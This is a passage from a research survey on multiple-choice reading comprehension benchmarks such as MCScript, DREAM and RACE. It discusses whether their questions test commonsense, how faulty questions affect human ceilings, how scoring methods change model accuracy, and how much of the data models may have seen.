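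Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the same weakness when it answered directly, and lost most of it when it first reasoned step by step.

| RACE-H, Gemini 3 Flash | Passage first | Passage last | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 83.2% | 65.1% | 61.8% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 94.1% | 91.6% | 72.2% |

Without reasoning, the model scored only about three points higher with the passage placed last than with no passage, but 21 points higher with the passage placed first. The questions were identical, so the low score with the passage last reflects how the model processes text, not what RACE requires. Reasoning also raised the score without a passage by about ten points, so better guessing may explain part of the improvement in the other two columns.

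## Whether the questions need commonsense

Some questions have answers that the passage never states, so a reader has to supply them from general knowledge. These questions are an imperfect test of commonsense, because everyday questions tend to have the same answer every time. For example, nearly every shower takes a few minutes, so a program trained on some questions about showers can choose "a few minutes" again, even if it has learned nothing else about washing.

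MCScript's own labels mark 27.4% of its questions as needing outside knowledge, and DREAM's mark 33.7%. These labels describe how people would answer, so researchers have tested what programs need by comparing systems with and without a source of such knowledge.

### Typical answers in MCScript

One of MCScript's script-based questions asks whether anyone had to pay to borrow a library book. The story doesn't mention payment, but a reader who knows how libraries work will answer no. Other questions ask whether the parents or the children packed a picnic, whether someone threw away a used nappy or kept it for a while, and whether a shower took a few minutes or a few hours.

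The Stanford Attentive Reader, trained on MCScript, answered 75.2% of the script-based questions correctly and 70.9% of the text-based questions. Ostermann and colleagues found this surprising. They explained that many script-based questions have a typical answer regardless of the story, and that the model had apparently memorised these answers.

They also found that the reader usually gave little weight to the relevant part of a story, even when that part contained the answer word for word. A simpler network, which only averages the word vectors of each text, scored within two points of it overall. Both findings suggest that the reader made little use of the stories. They don't show where it learned the answers, because its word vectors came from other text and may already have contained some everyday knowledge.

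*MITRE at SemEval-2018 Task 11* (Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues, 2018) describes a simpler program for MCScript, a logistic regression classifier that gives each feature of an answer option a fixed weight and adds up the weights. The features are text lengths, counts of shared words, individual words in the option, words that the option shares with the story, and pairs of a question word and an option word. The classifier has no word vectors or database of facts, so all its weights come from the training questions. It still scored 79.7% on the test portion, which gives a clearer view of how much a program can learn from the training questions alone. When Ostermann and colleagues rebuilt it for a later study, it answered 76% of the script-based questions correctly.

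Some of the weights are easy to interpret. The word "hour" in an option counts against it (−1.09), while "narrator" counts in its favour (1.98). If the options are "a few hours" and "a few minutes", the weight for "hour" favours the correct answer to the shower question. It would also favour "a few minutes" for pumping up a tyre, which is right, and for watching a film, which is wrong. The classifier has learned that most MCScript stories cover a short time, but script knowledge would have to include the difference between how long a shower and a film last.

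Merkhofer and colleagues also sorted some of the training questions by the kind of inference they involve, and concluded that a system could do the task without knowledge from outside the story. Their results suggest that a system hardly needs the story itself, since a network given only the questions and options scored 73.2% on the development set.

### Knowledge bases in the 2018 competition

The SemEval competition on MCScript was meant to show how much commonsense knowledge helps. The organisers offered teams three collections of event sequences, which are short lists of the steps in an activity. The collections covered 90 of MCScript's 110 activities. Teams could also use ConceptNet, which stores general knowledge as labelled links between words.

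Of the 24 teams that entered, 11 described their systems, and only three of those used a source of commonsense knowledge. The table's last column gives accuracy on five activities that are not in the training set.

| System | Commonsense source | All questions | Script-based | Text-based | Unseen activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuanfudao | ConceptNet | 84% | 82% | 85% | 79% |
| MITRE | None | 82% | 79% | 83% | 78% |
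| Jiangnan | None | 81% | 80% | 81% | 75% |
| ELiRF-UPV | ConceptNet | 75% | 82% | 73% | 70% |
| YNU Deep | None | 75% | 79% | 73% | 66% |
| ZMU | None | 74% | 80% | 72% | 66% |
| ECNU | None | 73% | 77% | 72% | 69% |
| YNU AI1799 | None | 72% | 76% | 71% | 67% |
| YNU-HPCC | None | 71% | 78% | 69% | 64% |
| CSReader | None | 63% | 64% | 63% | 59% |
| IUCM | Event sequences | 61% | 54% | 64% | 58% |
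| Attentive reader (baseline) | None | 72% | 75% | 71% | 69% |
| Sliding window (baseline) | None | 55% | 53% | 56% | 52% |

The three teams with a commonsense source came first, fourth and last. They averaged 73%, compared with 74% for the other eight. The two systems that used ConceptNet tied for the best score on script-based questions, but two systems without it scored only two points lower. Ostermann and colleagues report that most differences between the top teams on these questions were not statistically significant.

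Text-based questions affected the ranking more than script-based ones. The top nine systems are within 6 points of each other on script-based questions but 16 points apart on text-based ones. The competition, though about commonsense, therefore mainly rewarded systems that were better at finding answers in the story.

Comparing whole systems is a crude way to measure the value of a knowledge base, because the systems differ in many other ways. In *Yuanfudao at SemEval-2018 Task 11*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed one part at a time from their system, TriAN. For each word of the story, TriAN checks whether ConceptNet links it to any word in the question or the answer option. It then appends ten numbers representing the type of link to the word's vector. If there are several types, it picks one at random.

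| Version of TriAN | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full single model | 81.9% |
| Without ConceptNet | 81.1% |
| Without first training on RACE | 80.5% |
| Without part-of-speech labels | 81.3% |
| Trained only on RACE | 64.3% |

ConceptNet raised TriAN's accuracy by 0.9 points, or about 24 of the 2,797 test questions. Part-of-speech labels helped nearly as much, although they contain no knowledge of the world. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that TriAN has no component that reasons explicitly with the facts it looks up. The small gain may therefore mean that the questions rarely need ConceptNet, or that TriAN made poor use of it.

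The event sequences helped even less, although they describe the same activities as the stories. IUCM gained at most 0.3 points from them, and CSReader gained nothing from a similar collection. IUCM's system chooses answers by counting shared words, so it could make little use of the order of events.

The five unseen activities are a check on memorisation, because a system that has learned the usual answers to questions about one activity can't use them for another. The ten systems that learned from the training questions lost about six points on average when the activity was new. The sliding window and IUCM, which did not learn from those questions, lost three points each, so perhaps half of the six-point drop came from harder questions.

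Answers tied to a particular activity thus seem to explain only a few points of these systems' scores. Cruder habits, such as avoiding options with the word "hour", still work when the activity is new. Real commonsense would too, so the comparison can't be used to distinguish them. All 11 systems answered the same 19.3% of the test questions correctly, including many commonsense questions with a standard answer, such as how long it took to pump up some tyres.

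### Deleting the answer from the story: MCScript2.0

In 2019, Ostermann and colleagues accepted that systems could do well on MCScript without commonsense knowledge, and blamed its overly general questions. For example, when a question asked where people washed their hair or made scrambled eggs, the answer was nearly always "in the shower" or "on the stove".

The questions that were hard for the classifier weren't much better as tests of script knowledge. In a random sample of 50 questions it answered wrongly, script knowledge was at most marginally relevant to over 90%. One asked whether planting a tree would have been easier with help. A reader can answer yes without knowing the steps of planting a tree.

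MCScript2.0 was an attempt to get specific questions whose answers were still missing from the story. The collection had five steps:

1. The researchers kept MCScript's 2,119 stories and collected 1,800 more about 90 new activities.
2. They selected roughly every fourth sentence of a story as a target, skipping sentences that were too long or contained fewer than two noun phrases.
3. Software marked phrases in the target sentences. Some workers wrote questions that a marked noun phrase would answer, and others asked about the time or duration of a marked event. The software rejected yes/no questions.
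4. The researchers deleted the target sentences. As for MCScript, five workers then labelled each question and wrote answers to it, but they saw only what was left of the story.
5. After choosing the final answers, they had assistants check the data by hand. The assistants deleted 3,388 questions that were nonsensical or duplicates.

In the third step, workers at first saw only a highlighted sentence. Many of their questions were again too general or made no sense, so the researchers gave them individual phrases to ask about.

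The instructions to workers used a story about a camping trip. In the target sentence, the campers pitch their tent and then make a fire to cook dinner. The sample questions are "What did they pitch after arriving?" and "What did they light to make dinner?" After the target sentence is removed, the campers still put the food on the fire in the next sentence, so a reader can answer the second question from the text. Answering the first now requires knowing what campers do when they arrive. But "pitch" and "tent" occur together so often that a program could also answer it from word association.

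In the final dataset, 50% of the 19,821 questions are script-based and 40% are text-based. For the other 10%, most workers thought the question was answerable, but no majority agreed on whether it was script-based or text-based. Script-based questions are most common among those that begin with "when" or "how", at over 60%. A story usually mentions an event only once, so deleting that sentence removes the event from the story, whereas people and objects tend to be mentioned again.

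The new collection method therefore nearly doubled the share of script-based questions. It also made them harder for programs, as the scores of three systems on both datasets show.

| System | MCScript, text-based | MCScript, script-based | MCScript2.0, text-based | MCScript2.0, script-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81% | 76% | 67% | 56% |
| Attentive reader | 71% | 75% | 68% | 63% |
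| TriAN | 81% | 79% | 78% | 67% |

The two neural systems lost 12 points on script-based questions but only three on text-based ones, while people still scored 97% overall. The classifier's larger losses are weaker evidence because the researchers had used it to select the distractors.

These results are what we would expect if the new questions required more script knowledge, but they don't prove it. About two thirds of TriAN's overall drop in accuracy came from the change in answer selection, and a distractor can be hard to reject for reasons unrelated to commonsense. The scores without passages are also ambiguous. BERT scored 73.6% on MCScript2.0 after training without passages, which is compatible with the questions requiring script knowledge, since a system that knew every script-based answer and guessed on the rest would score about 75%. Its 68.1% after training on the answer options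 alone is more worrying, because a model trained without the questions can hardly use script knowledge to answer them.

#### Pretrained models on the new questions

MCScript2.0 soon stopped being difficult. In *Commonsense Inference in Natural Language Processing (COIN)*, Ostermann, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reported on a second competition, in which five teams entered systems for the dataset. All five used pretrained language models, either BERT or the newer XLNet.

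| System | Pretrained model | Knowledge base | All questions | Script-based | Unseen activities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSH-SJTU | XLNet | None | 90.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |
| IIT-KGP | BERT and XLNet | None | 90.5% | 89.4% | 93.1% |
| BLCU-NLP | BERT | None | 84.2% | 81.2% | 83.8% |
| JDA | BERT | ConceptNet and two others | 80.7% | 77.5% | 79.6% |
| KARNA | BERT | ConceptNet | 73.3% | 69.7% | 72.9% |
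| TriAN (baseline) | None | ConceptNet | 71.5% | 66.6% | 67.3% |

The two teams with knowledge bases came last, though probably for other reasons. Both found in their own tests that the added knowledge helped. The three teams above them had also trained on RACE, and the top two used XLNet. The winning team found that adding WordNet, a database of word meanings, improved a BERT system but not an XLNet one, perhaps because XLNet had already learned much of the same information from ordinary text.

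Ostermann and colleagues wrote that all the systems did better on the unseen activities than overall, but their table shows this only for the top two. Those two evidently did not depend on training questions about the same activities. However, they had been pretrained on enormous amounts of text, which surely included descriptions of everyday activities, so the activities were not unseen in the way they were for a network trained mainly on MCScript.

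The best system scored only 0.3 points lower on script-based questions than it did overall. Many of its errors were on questions about the usual order of events. One such question in MCScript2.0 is whether people put the nozzle in the tank before or after filling up with petrol. The organisers concluded that the field needed tests of more than what a system can learn from the "redundancy of large-scale corpora", meaning the repetition of facts in many forms across large collections of text.

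### What pretraining adds on DREAM

Sun and colleagues tested each of their three DREAM systems with and without some form of what they call general world knowledge. The scores are for the development set, where random guessing gets about 33%.

| System | Source of knowledge | With it | Without it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended sliding window | ConceptNet word vectors | 51.4% | 46.7% | 4.7 |
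| Decision trees | ConceptNet vectors and links, word co-occurrence in Reddit posts | 53.3% | 47.1% | 6.2 |
| Fine-tuned language model | Pretraining on thousands of books | 57.6% | 36.2% | 21.4 |

They took these losses as evidence that world knowledge is useful for DREAM. But for the first two systems, the added information mainly shows which words are related, and a good thesaurus might help nearly as much. To measure how much ConceptNet's facts help, one would need to replace its vectors with ordinary word vectors instead of removing them.

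In one example, a man who hates onions has decided to eat them often because he has read that they protect people from flu and colds. The question is what we learn about him, and the correct answer is that he is health-conscious. The decision trees got this wrong without their knowledge features. But the man also says that taste is less important than health, so the missing knowledge may have been only that "health" is related to "health-conscious".

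The three kinds of information in the decision trees also overlap. Removing any one of them lowers the score by 0.6 to 1.9 points, and these losses add up to 3.1 points, half the loss from removing all three together. When one is missing, the other two can apparently partly replace it.

The language model's loss of 21.4 points without pretraining is the most striking result and the hardest to interpret. Pretraining on books can teach a network that Christmas Day is 25 December, but it also teaches the network English. A network without pretraining has to learn grammar, the meanings of words, and how a question relates to a text from only DREAM's 6,116 training questions.

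The score without pretraining suggests that much of this was missing. The original sliding window, which has no world knowledge, scored 42.6% on the same questions, over six points more than the network. A network that had lost only its world knowledge should still have been able to match words, so at least part of the 21.4 points must come from skills other than commonsense.

With pretraining, the network answered 53.4% of the commonsense questions correctly and 57.0% of the matching questions, which need no outside knowledge. If pretraining mainly supplied knowledge, removing it should lower the commonsense score much more than the matching score. Sun and colleagues gave only the overall score for the network without pretraining, so their results don't show whether this happens.

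#### Training in inference

Later experiments with BERT also suggest that world knowledge was only part of what systems lacked on DREAM. In *MMM*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2019) trained BERT first on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and then on RACE and DREAM together. The model scored 72.6% on DREAM's development set, compared with 69.5% without the inference stage and 68.5% without RACE.

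In one dialogue, a woman warns a man, "You'll forget your head if you're not careful." The question is what she thinks of him, and the answer is that he is too careless. A reader has to understand the idiom and what it implies, which is closer to knowing the language than to knowing facts about the world. The distinction isn't sharp, however, and the sentence pairs used for inference training may also contain everyday facts.

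DREAM's dialogues label the speakers "w" and "m", while the questions refer to "the woman" and "the man". Writing the labels out in full raised the score by 1.2 points, more than TriAN gained from ConceptNet on MCScript.

With the same training, RoBERTa reached 88.9% on DREAM and 95.8% on MCScript, again without a knowledge base. Jin and colleagues had come within about two points of human performance on MCScript a year after the first competition. A system evidently doesn't need a knowledge base to answer these questions, but its score doesn't show whether it reasons about everyday situations or has learned which words usually go together.

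### Stories that change the usual answer

A better test would keep the question and the options but change the story so that the usual answer becomes wrong. For example, a man might step into the shower after breakfast and come out to find his family has already finished lunch. The story gives no duration, but the shower must have taken a few hours. A program that reasons from the story and its knowledge of mealtimes should change its answer, while one that relies on the usual link between showers and minutes will still choose minutes.

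Each altered story should be scored together with an ordinary one. A program that doesn't use the story gives the same answer for both, so it gets exactly one right. It scores 50% on single questions but 0% on complete pairs, where random guessing scores 25%. The same program could score above 70% on MCScript as it stands.

The altered stories should not state the answer directly. If the man said he had showered for two hours, a program could find the answer by matching words. If every strange story had a strange answer, a program could learn to choose the less likely option whenever something in the text looked odd. Some altered stories should therefore contain an unusual detail that leaves the usual answer correct, such as a family eating lunch at nine in the morning.

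Researchers have already used parts of this method. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger changed the answer options of a science question instead of the text, and Liusie and colleagues found a few questions in RACE++ whose passages contradict what is normally true.

MCScript may happen to contain some usable pairs, because its makers matched each question with two stories on average. If the correct answer differs between the two stories, a program can't get both right by giving the usual answer. Workers wrote the answer options separately for each story, so a researcher would first have to give both versions of the question the same two options.

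## What a score can mean: faulty questions, human ceilings and scoring methods

Even a perfect reader would probably not score 100% on these tests, because some questions have two defensible answers or none, and some have the wrong option marked as correct. The human ceiling is the highest score a careful reader could get despite these faults. It matters most for RACE, because recent models score above one estimate of its ceiling and below another.

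### How many RACE questions are faulty

Lai and colleagues put the ceiling for human performance on RACE at 94.5%, the share of the questions they checked that were valid. They counted a question as valid if it was unambiguous and had a correct answer. Crowd workers answered 73.3% of a sample of 500 questions correctly, but Lai and colleagues did not use that figure as the ceiling because they could not be sure that every worker had read the long high school passages carefully.

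So 94.5% is the share of valid questions, not a score anyone achieved. It is slightly too low as a ceiling, because a reader will get some invalid questions right by luck. Guessing among four options on the invalid 5.5% would bring the total to 95.9%.

Berzak and colleagues had people who were not involved in making RACE check the validity of 648 questions from its test portion, half from middle school exams and half from high school exams. Three crowd workers read each question with its passage and said whether it had one correct answer, more than one, or none. For 18.3% of the questions, all three said that the question did not have exactly one correct answer.

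They then estimated a ceiling from these judgements:

ceiling = average of sᵢ, where sᵢ = 1 for a valid question and 1/mᵢ for an invalid one

Here mᵢ is the average number of options that the workers accepted as correct, and a worker who accepted none is counted as accepting all four. If two workers accept two options each and the third accepts none, mᵢ is (2 + 2 + 4) / 3, or 2.67, and the question adds 0.375 to the total instead of 1. This is roughly the chance of picking the marked answer at random from the acceptable options. The result for RACE was 88.8%.

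Finally, they brought 12 university students into a laboratory, where it is easier to make sure people pay attention than it is online. Between them, the students answered 216 RACE questions and got 84.7% right, after weighting for the larger share of high school questions in the test portion. The table's last column gives the results for OneStopQA, which Berzak and colleagues wrote themselves.

| | RACE-M | RACE-H | RACE | OneStopQA |
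|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers' score, Lai and colleagues | 85.1% | 69.4% | 73.3% | |
| Valid questions, Lai and colleagues | 95.4% | 94.2% | 94.5% | |
| Crowd workers' score, Berzak and colleagues | 85.8% | 70.3% | 74.8% | 80.7% |
| Unanimously judged faulty | 8.0% | 22.5% | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Estimated ceiling | 94.7% | 86.4% | 88.8% | 97.9% |
| Students in the laboratory | 90.7% | 82.2% | 84.7% | 95.3% |

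The two studies report nearly the same performance for crowd workers, but the later study reports a share of faulty questions more than three times as high.

The way the researchers asked may partly explain why crowd workers in the RACE study labelled only 5.8% of the questions ambiguous or insufficient. The workers had to answer each question and then choose one of five labels, four of which described the kind of thinking it needed. Someone who has just settled on an answer has little reason to look for a second one, whereas Berzak and colleagues asked directly whether there was a second answer.

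A direct question might also make people see faults where there are none, but this can't be the main explanation, because each worker judged questions from both datasets and the figure for OneStopQA was only 3.4% with the same wording. Random carelessness can't be the main explanation either. If each worker wrongly rejected one good question in five, independently of the others, fewer than 1% of good questions would be rejected by all three.

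Workers can make the same mistake, and are more likely to with long passages. A RACE-H passage has about 350 words, while a OneStopQA paragraph has between 110 and 140. If the sentence with the answer is easy to miss, three people may all miss it and report that no option is correct. This could account for some of the 22.5% for RACE-H.

The laboratory result supports the lower ceiling only weakly, because with 108 questions from each part of RACE, chance alone could move the 84.7% by about five points in either direction. Berzak and colleagues concluded that people fall short of 100% on RACE mainly because questions are poor, not because they are hard. They estimated that faulty questions account for 11 of the 15 points the students lost.

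### An expert review of the high school questions

Zyrianova and colleagues examined the RACE-H test set question by question. The first author, who had taught English as a foreign language, did most of the analysis, and the three researchers met regularly to discuss difficult cases. They excluded questions about vocabulary or text structure, along with four texts made up of lists or tables, which left 3,424 questions on 1,038 passages.

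Only 200 of these questions had no problems in the passage, question or options. Zyrianova and colleagues counted every error, down to a missing space after a comma, which makes the result look far worse than the 22.5% in the table above. They called a problem severe if it could prevent a reader from understanding something or make the content unclear. Severe problems still include ordinary spelling and grammar mistakes. By their definitions, 1,326 questions had no severe problem and 2,098 had at least one. In 1,203 cases the severe problem was in the passage, and the question and options were fine.

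A reader can usually understand a sentence with a misspelt word, so most of these errors should hardly affect the ceiling. The errors that matter change which answers are acceptable. The largest group of these is 283 questions (8.3%) that more than one option answers correctly. In another 41, the passage and the options do not match.

These counts are closer to the 5.8% of RACE-H questions that Lai and colleagues found invalid than to the crowd workers' 22.5%. If each of the 283 questions has two acceptable answers and there are no other faults, a careful reader would score

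100 − 8.3 / 2 = 95.9%

The 95.9% figure is almost ten points above the 86.4% ceiling that Berzak and colleagues calculated for the same part of RACE. The true value could be lower than 95.9%, because other faults also lower scores. But an experienced teacher is used to picking the best of several options, while a crowd worker may call a question faulty as soon as a second option seems defensible. The share of questions judged faulty therefore depends on whether "correct" means acceptable or best.

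Zyrianova and colleagues published their annotations online but reported no rewritten questions, although the study's subtitle mentions modifications. Other researchers can use the annotations to test a model on only the 1,326 questions without severe problems. Testing on only the 200 flawless questions is less useful, because a score of 90% on so few questions has a margin of error of about four points.

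They also rated the difficulty of 1,181 questions with a scheme from adult literacy research. Part of the scheme measures how closely the question and the correct answer match the wording of the passage. Fewer than 100 of the questions needed only a literal or synonymous match, and 474 needed inference to connect the passage with both the question and the answer. This is further evidence that people can answer few RACE-H questions by simply looking up the answer in the passage.

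Another annotation marks the part of the passage that each option is based on. Option A tends to draw on the first third of the passage and option D on the end. Teachers seem to have worked through the text from top to bottom as they wrote the options. The pattern doesn't reveal which option is correct, so it matters less for programs that answer questions than for programs that write them. A question-writing program that copied this order could look better than it is when researchers compare its output with RACE.

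### Human scores on the other tests

The MCTest, MCScript and DREAM papers all reported human scores above 95%. The last column of the table corrects each score for guessing by rescaling it so that chance level is 0% and a perfect score is 100%.

| Test | Who answered | Questions | Score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC160 | Crowd workers, about ten per story | All 640 | 97.7% | 96.9% |
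| MC500 | Crowd workers, about ten per story | All 2,000 | 96.9% | 95.9% |
| MCScript | Two trained annotators | All 2,797 in the test portion | 98.2% | 96.4% |
| DREAM | Two annotators | About 510 from the test portion | 95.5% | 93.3% |
| RACE | 12 students in a laboratory | 216 from the test portion | 84.7% | 79.6% |

MCScript has the highest raw score but not the highest score corrected for guessing, because its questions have two options and a person who doesn't know the answer has an even chance of choosing the right one. The correction does not remove the other differences between the procedures.

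Richardson and colleagues left out raters who answered fewer than 80% of MCTest's questions correctly. These raters made 4.2% of the judgements, so including them could have lowered the MC500 score by at most about four points. The same rule would raise the human score on RACE by much more, because the average crowd worker there scored below 80%.

The MCTest scores also come from repaired questions. Before the repairs, raters had scored 95.3% on both MC160 and MC500. MCScript had been checked even more, so most of the faults that could have lowered the annotators' score were gone by the time Ostermann and colleagues had two trained annotators answer the test portion. Nobody repaired RACE's questions in this way before students and crowd workers answered them.

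Sun and colleagues reported two human figures for DREAM. Two annotators averaged 95.5% on a quarter of the test set and judged 98.6% of those questions valid. The 98.6% therefore corresponds to RACE's 94.5%, and comparing it with the students' 84.7% on RACE would exaggerate the difference between the two datasets.

DREAM may have fewer faulty questions than RACE, although both come from English exams in China. Its dialogues are short, which makes the questions easier to check. Cutting the questions to three options may also have repaired some by accident. If a four-option question had a second defensible answer, randomly removing one of the three options marked wrong had a one in three chance of deleting it.

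### Model scores since 2013

The first published systems scored far below people on all four tests. The table shows their best scores, and then those of fine-tuned RoBERTa.

| Test | Best early system | RoBERTa, trained on this test | RoBERTa, with additional training | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC160 | 67.6% (2013) | 81.7% | 97.1% | 97.7% |
| MC500 | 60.8% (2013) | 90.5% | 95.3% | 96.9% |
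| MCScript | 72.0% (2018) | 94.0% | 95.8% | 98.2% |
| DREAM | 59.5% (2019) | 85.0% | 88.9% | 95.5% |
| RACE | 44.1% (2017) | 82.9% | | 84.7% |

When Jin and colleagues also trained the model on sentence inference and RACE, its score rose most on MC160, by 15.4 points. MC160 has only 280 training questions, which were evidently too few for the model to learn the format.

Word-matching programs score higher on MC160 than on MC500, but without the additional training, RoBERTa scored almost nine points lower on MC160 than on MC500, and BERT scored ten points lower. With the additional training, both models scored slightly higher on MC160. The stories and questions were the same throughout, so the earlier gap came from the amount of training, not the difficulty of the reading.

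Prompted models have since overtaken these results. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 96.7% on DREAM, slightly above the two annotators' score but below the 98.6% of questions they had judged valid. In 2026, the 11 models that Eltahir and colleagues tested averaged about 91% on RACE, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 94.1% on RACE-H with step-by-step reasoning.

All of these newer results are near or above the human scores. A difference of a few points between two current models on RACE is therefore weak evidence that one reads better, because it could just as well reflect how often each model picks the answer marked correct in faulty questions.

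### Above the human ceiling

Gemini 3 Flash scored almost eight points above the ceiling of 86.4% that Berzak and colleagues estimated for RACE-H. Suppose that the crowd workers were right about the 22.5% of questions they rejected, and that the model answered every valid question correctly. It would still have needed the marked answer in

(94.1 − 77.5) / 22.5 = 74%

of the faulty questions. The ceiling calculation allows only about 40%.

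The simplest explanation is that the estimate is too low. The calculation treats all acceptable options as equally good, but exam takers usually have to choose the best one, and they can often tell which of two acceptable options the teacher had in mind. The expert review's count of questions with overlapping options also suggests a higher ceiling of about 96%, just above the model's score.

The model may also have learned the habits of people who write exam questions. A fine-tuned model can learn these from RACE's training portion, and a prompted model from the many other exams in its pretraining text. For example, if the correct option tends to be the more moderate statement, a model may choose it even when the passage supports two options equally. Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.2% on RACE-H without seeing the passages, so it has ways to find the marked answer that do not depend on the text.

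A third possibility is that the model's pretraining data included the questions and their answers. The model could then reproduce the marked answer even when that answer is wrong.

Researchers could separate these explanations by asking experienced teachers to choose the best option for each faulty question without seeing the marked answers. If the teachers also agreed with the marked answer about three times in four, the low estimate of the ceiling would be enough to explain the high score. The most informative questions would be those where the teachers agree on a different answer, because a model that still chooses the marked one must be relying on habits or memory rather than good reading.

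Rewording the options in the faulty questions while keeping their style would help to distinguish habits from memory. A model that relies on habits should still prefer the same option, while one that remembers the original wording should lose its advantage.

### How researchers read a model's choice

A prompted model's score also depends on how researchers determine which option it chose. They can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options. The simplest way to calculate an option's probability is to multiply the probabilities of its words, but this puts long options at a disadvantage because every extra word lowers the product.

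Take the question of where James the Turtle went after the grocery store, and suppose that a model gives the words of two options these probabilities:

| Option | Probability of each word | Product | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| his room | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.0200 | 7.1 |
| **a fast food restaurant** (correct) | 0.3, 0.1, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.0168 | 2.8 |

By the product, the model chooses the wrong answer. The usual remedy is to average over the length of the option. *ADEPT* (2025), a paper on further pretraining of language models, describes the common form of this method, which picks the option with the lowest perplexity:

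perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pₖ)

Here n is the number of words or word pieces in the option, and pₖ is the probability of the k-th one given the question and everything before it. A low perplexity means the words were, on average, easy to predict. The restaurant option has the lowest perplexity, so the model chooses it.

Averaging can introduce the opposite bias. After "fast food", the word "restaurant" is easy to predict whether or not the option is correct, so long options with such predictable endings get a low perplexity for reasons unrelated to the passage. Neither version is right for every question, and the same model's accuracy can change depending on which one is used.

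The method suits base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to follow instructions. A base model may continue a question with another question instead of answering it, but it always assigns a probability to each option's wording. Later training makes a model more likely to answer, so researchers can ask it to give the letter of the correct option. If a developer reports a higher RACE score for the trained version than for the base version, the difference may come from the training, the change of scoring method, or both.

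#### Reading the letter from the first word

Answers given as letters can also be scored in more than one way. A researcher can let the model write its reply and look for a letter in it, or compare the probabilities of the letters before the model writes its first word, as Robinson and colleagues did. The second method is quicker and gives an answer for every question, even when the model would not have started its reply with a letter.

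Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, showed how badly this can go wrong in an experiment with RACE-H questions. A model wrote a short note about a passage, then answered a question about the passage from the note alone. Given the note and the question, the same model also forecast how many of 100 readers with only the note would answer correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90. The researchers took the forecast from the probabilities the model gave these five numbers at the start of its reply.

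However, the quoted RACE question ended with its own instruction to answer with A, B, C or D, and the model tended to follow that instruction first. In a test with 120 prepared notes, the small model Qwen3-4B's most probable first word was a letter in 118 cases. The five numbers together typically had a probability of about one in a quadrillion. The scoring program rescaled these values to add up to 1, which produced what looked like a normal forecast.

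The forecasts were no better than guessing. A common measure of such forecasts is the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5, and the three Qwen3 models averaged 0.49. The average rose to 0.62 when Guo and colleagues started the reply for the model with the words "Out of 100 such readers, about".

The same thing can happen on an ordinary RACE test, which does not ask for a forecast, if the model is likely to begin its answer with a phrase such as "The correct answer is". The letters then have little probability at the first position, and "A" may score highest among them only because it is also a common English word. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted answers before trusting a comparison between them, and also looking at the most probable word overall.

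Even a detail unrelated to reading, such as a space before the answer letter, can change which option counts as a model's answer, because many models treat "A" and " A" as different symbols. When the three Qwen3 models answered from their own notes, the two forms led to the same choice in 96% to 98% of 240 RACE-H questions.

#### Replies that do not fit an option

Waiting for the full reply avoids these problems but creates another, because some replies do not clearly match any option. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) gives results for the model Qwen2.5-7B on 1,172 questions from another multiple-choice test. Under one procedure, the evaluation matched only 1,035 replies to an option, and 924 of these were correct. The model's accuracy is 78.8% if the other replies count as wrong and 89.3% if they are left out. Across procedures, its accuracy on the same questions ranged from 48.1% to 91.0%.

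Reasoning before answering makes a large difference on RACE too. Without it, Gemini 3 Flash scored 83.2% on RACE-H, below the ceiling that Berzak and colleagues estimated. Anyone comparing a model with people therefore needs to state the scoring method as well as the source of the human figure.

### Whether models have seen the questions

A language model's pretraining text may include RACE's questions, either from copies of the dataset or from the websites the questions came from. Removing the dataset from that text would not remove the original exam pages. The dataset pairs every question with its answer in plain text. The exam pages may reveal fewer answers, because a program that collects only text would miss any stored as images.

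Sun and colleagues list their source websites in the dataset, so anyone who wants to remove the DREAM questions from pretraining text at least knows which sites to check.

The experiments without passages give some indication of how much models remember. A question and its four options are usually enough to identify a RACE item, so a model that had memorised the answer should often be able to give it without the passage. The 11 models that Eltahir and colleagues tested scored about 52% without the passage and 91% with it. Some of the correct answers without the passage must have been guesses based on clues in the options. So these models probably did not recall the answers to most of the questions, unless they needed the passage to trigger the memory.

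The argument is weaker for Gemini 3 Flash, because it scored 72.2% without the passages when it reasoned first, up from 61.8% when it didn't. The increase suggests that much of this success came from inference rather than recall, since a memorised answer should need little reasoning. But reasoning can also help a model recall something it has seen.

Fine-tuning may have exposed models to test questions more directly. Lai and colleagues removed duplicate articles, but Zyrianova and colleagues report that a later team still found some duplication in RACE. If one copy is in the training portion and another is in the test portion, a model can learn the answer to a test question during fine-tuning. The size of this effect depends on the number of such copies, and deleting them from the training portion would remove it.

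### What researchers use RACE for now

RACE scores no longer separate good models clearly, but the benchmark is still useful as a large collection of passages with questions. Ok and Lee used it to study the order of a prompt, and Guo and colleagues to study scoring. Such experiments compare the same model under two conditions, and a faulty question does less harm because it is equally faulty in both.

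Other researchers use RACE to train programs that write questions. *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a program that writes questions at a chosen level of difficulty. Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of outputs, one better than the other. RACE suits this method because most of its passages have several questions. But RACE has no difficulty ratings, so the researchers first estimated them with item response theory, a statistical method for working out how difficult questions are from the pattern of right and wrong answers.

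Faulty questions are a greater risk for this use. If the marked answer is wrong or a second option is equally good, even strong readers will often be marked wrong, so the question looks difficult in the statistics. A program trained on such ratings could learn to make its questions harder by making them ambiguous.

*Ordinality in Discrete-level Question Difficulty Estimation* (2025) avoids this problem by measuring difficulty by the level of the exam. It uses RACE++ to test whether a program can tell if a question comes from a middle school, high school or university exam. One program was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 62.0% for always answering "high school". However, the passages for older students are longer and use more varied vocabulary, so a program could recognise the level of many exams from the passage alone, without learning what makes one question about a passage harder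 than another.
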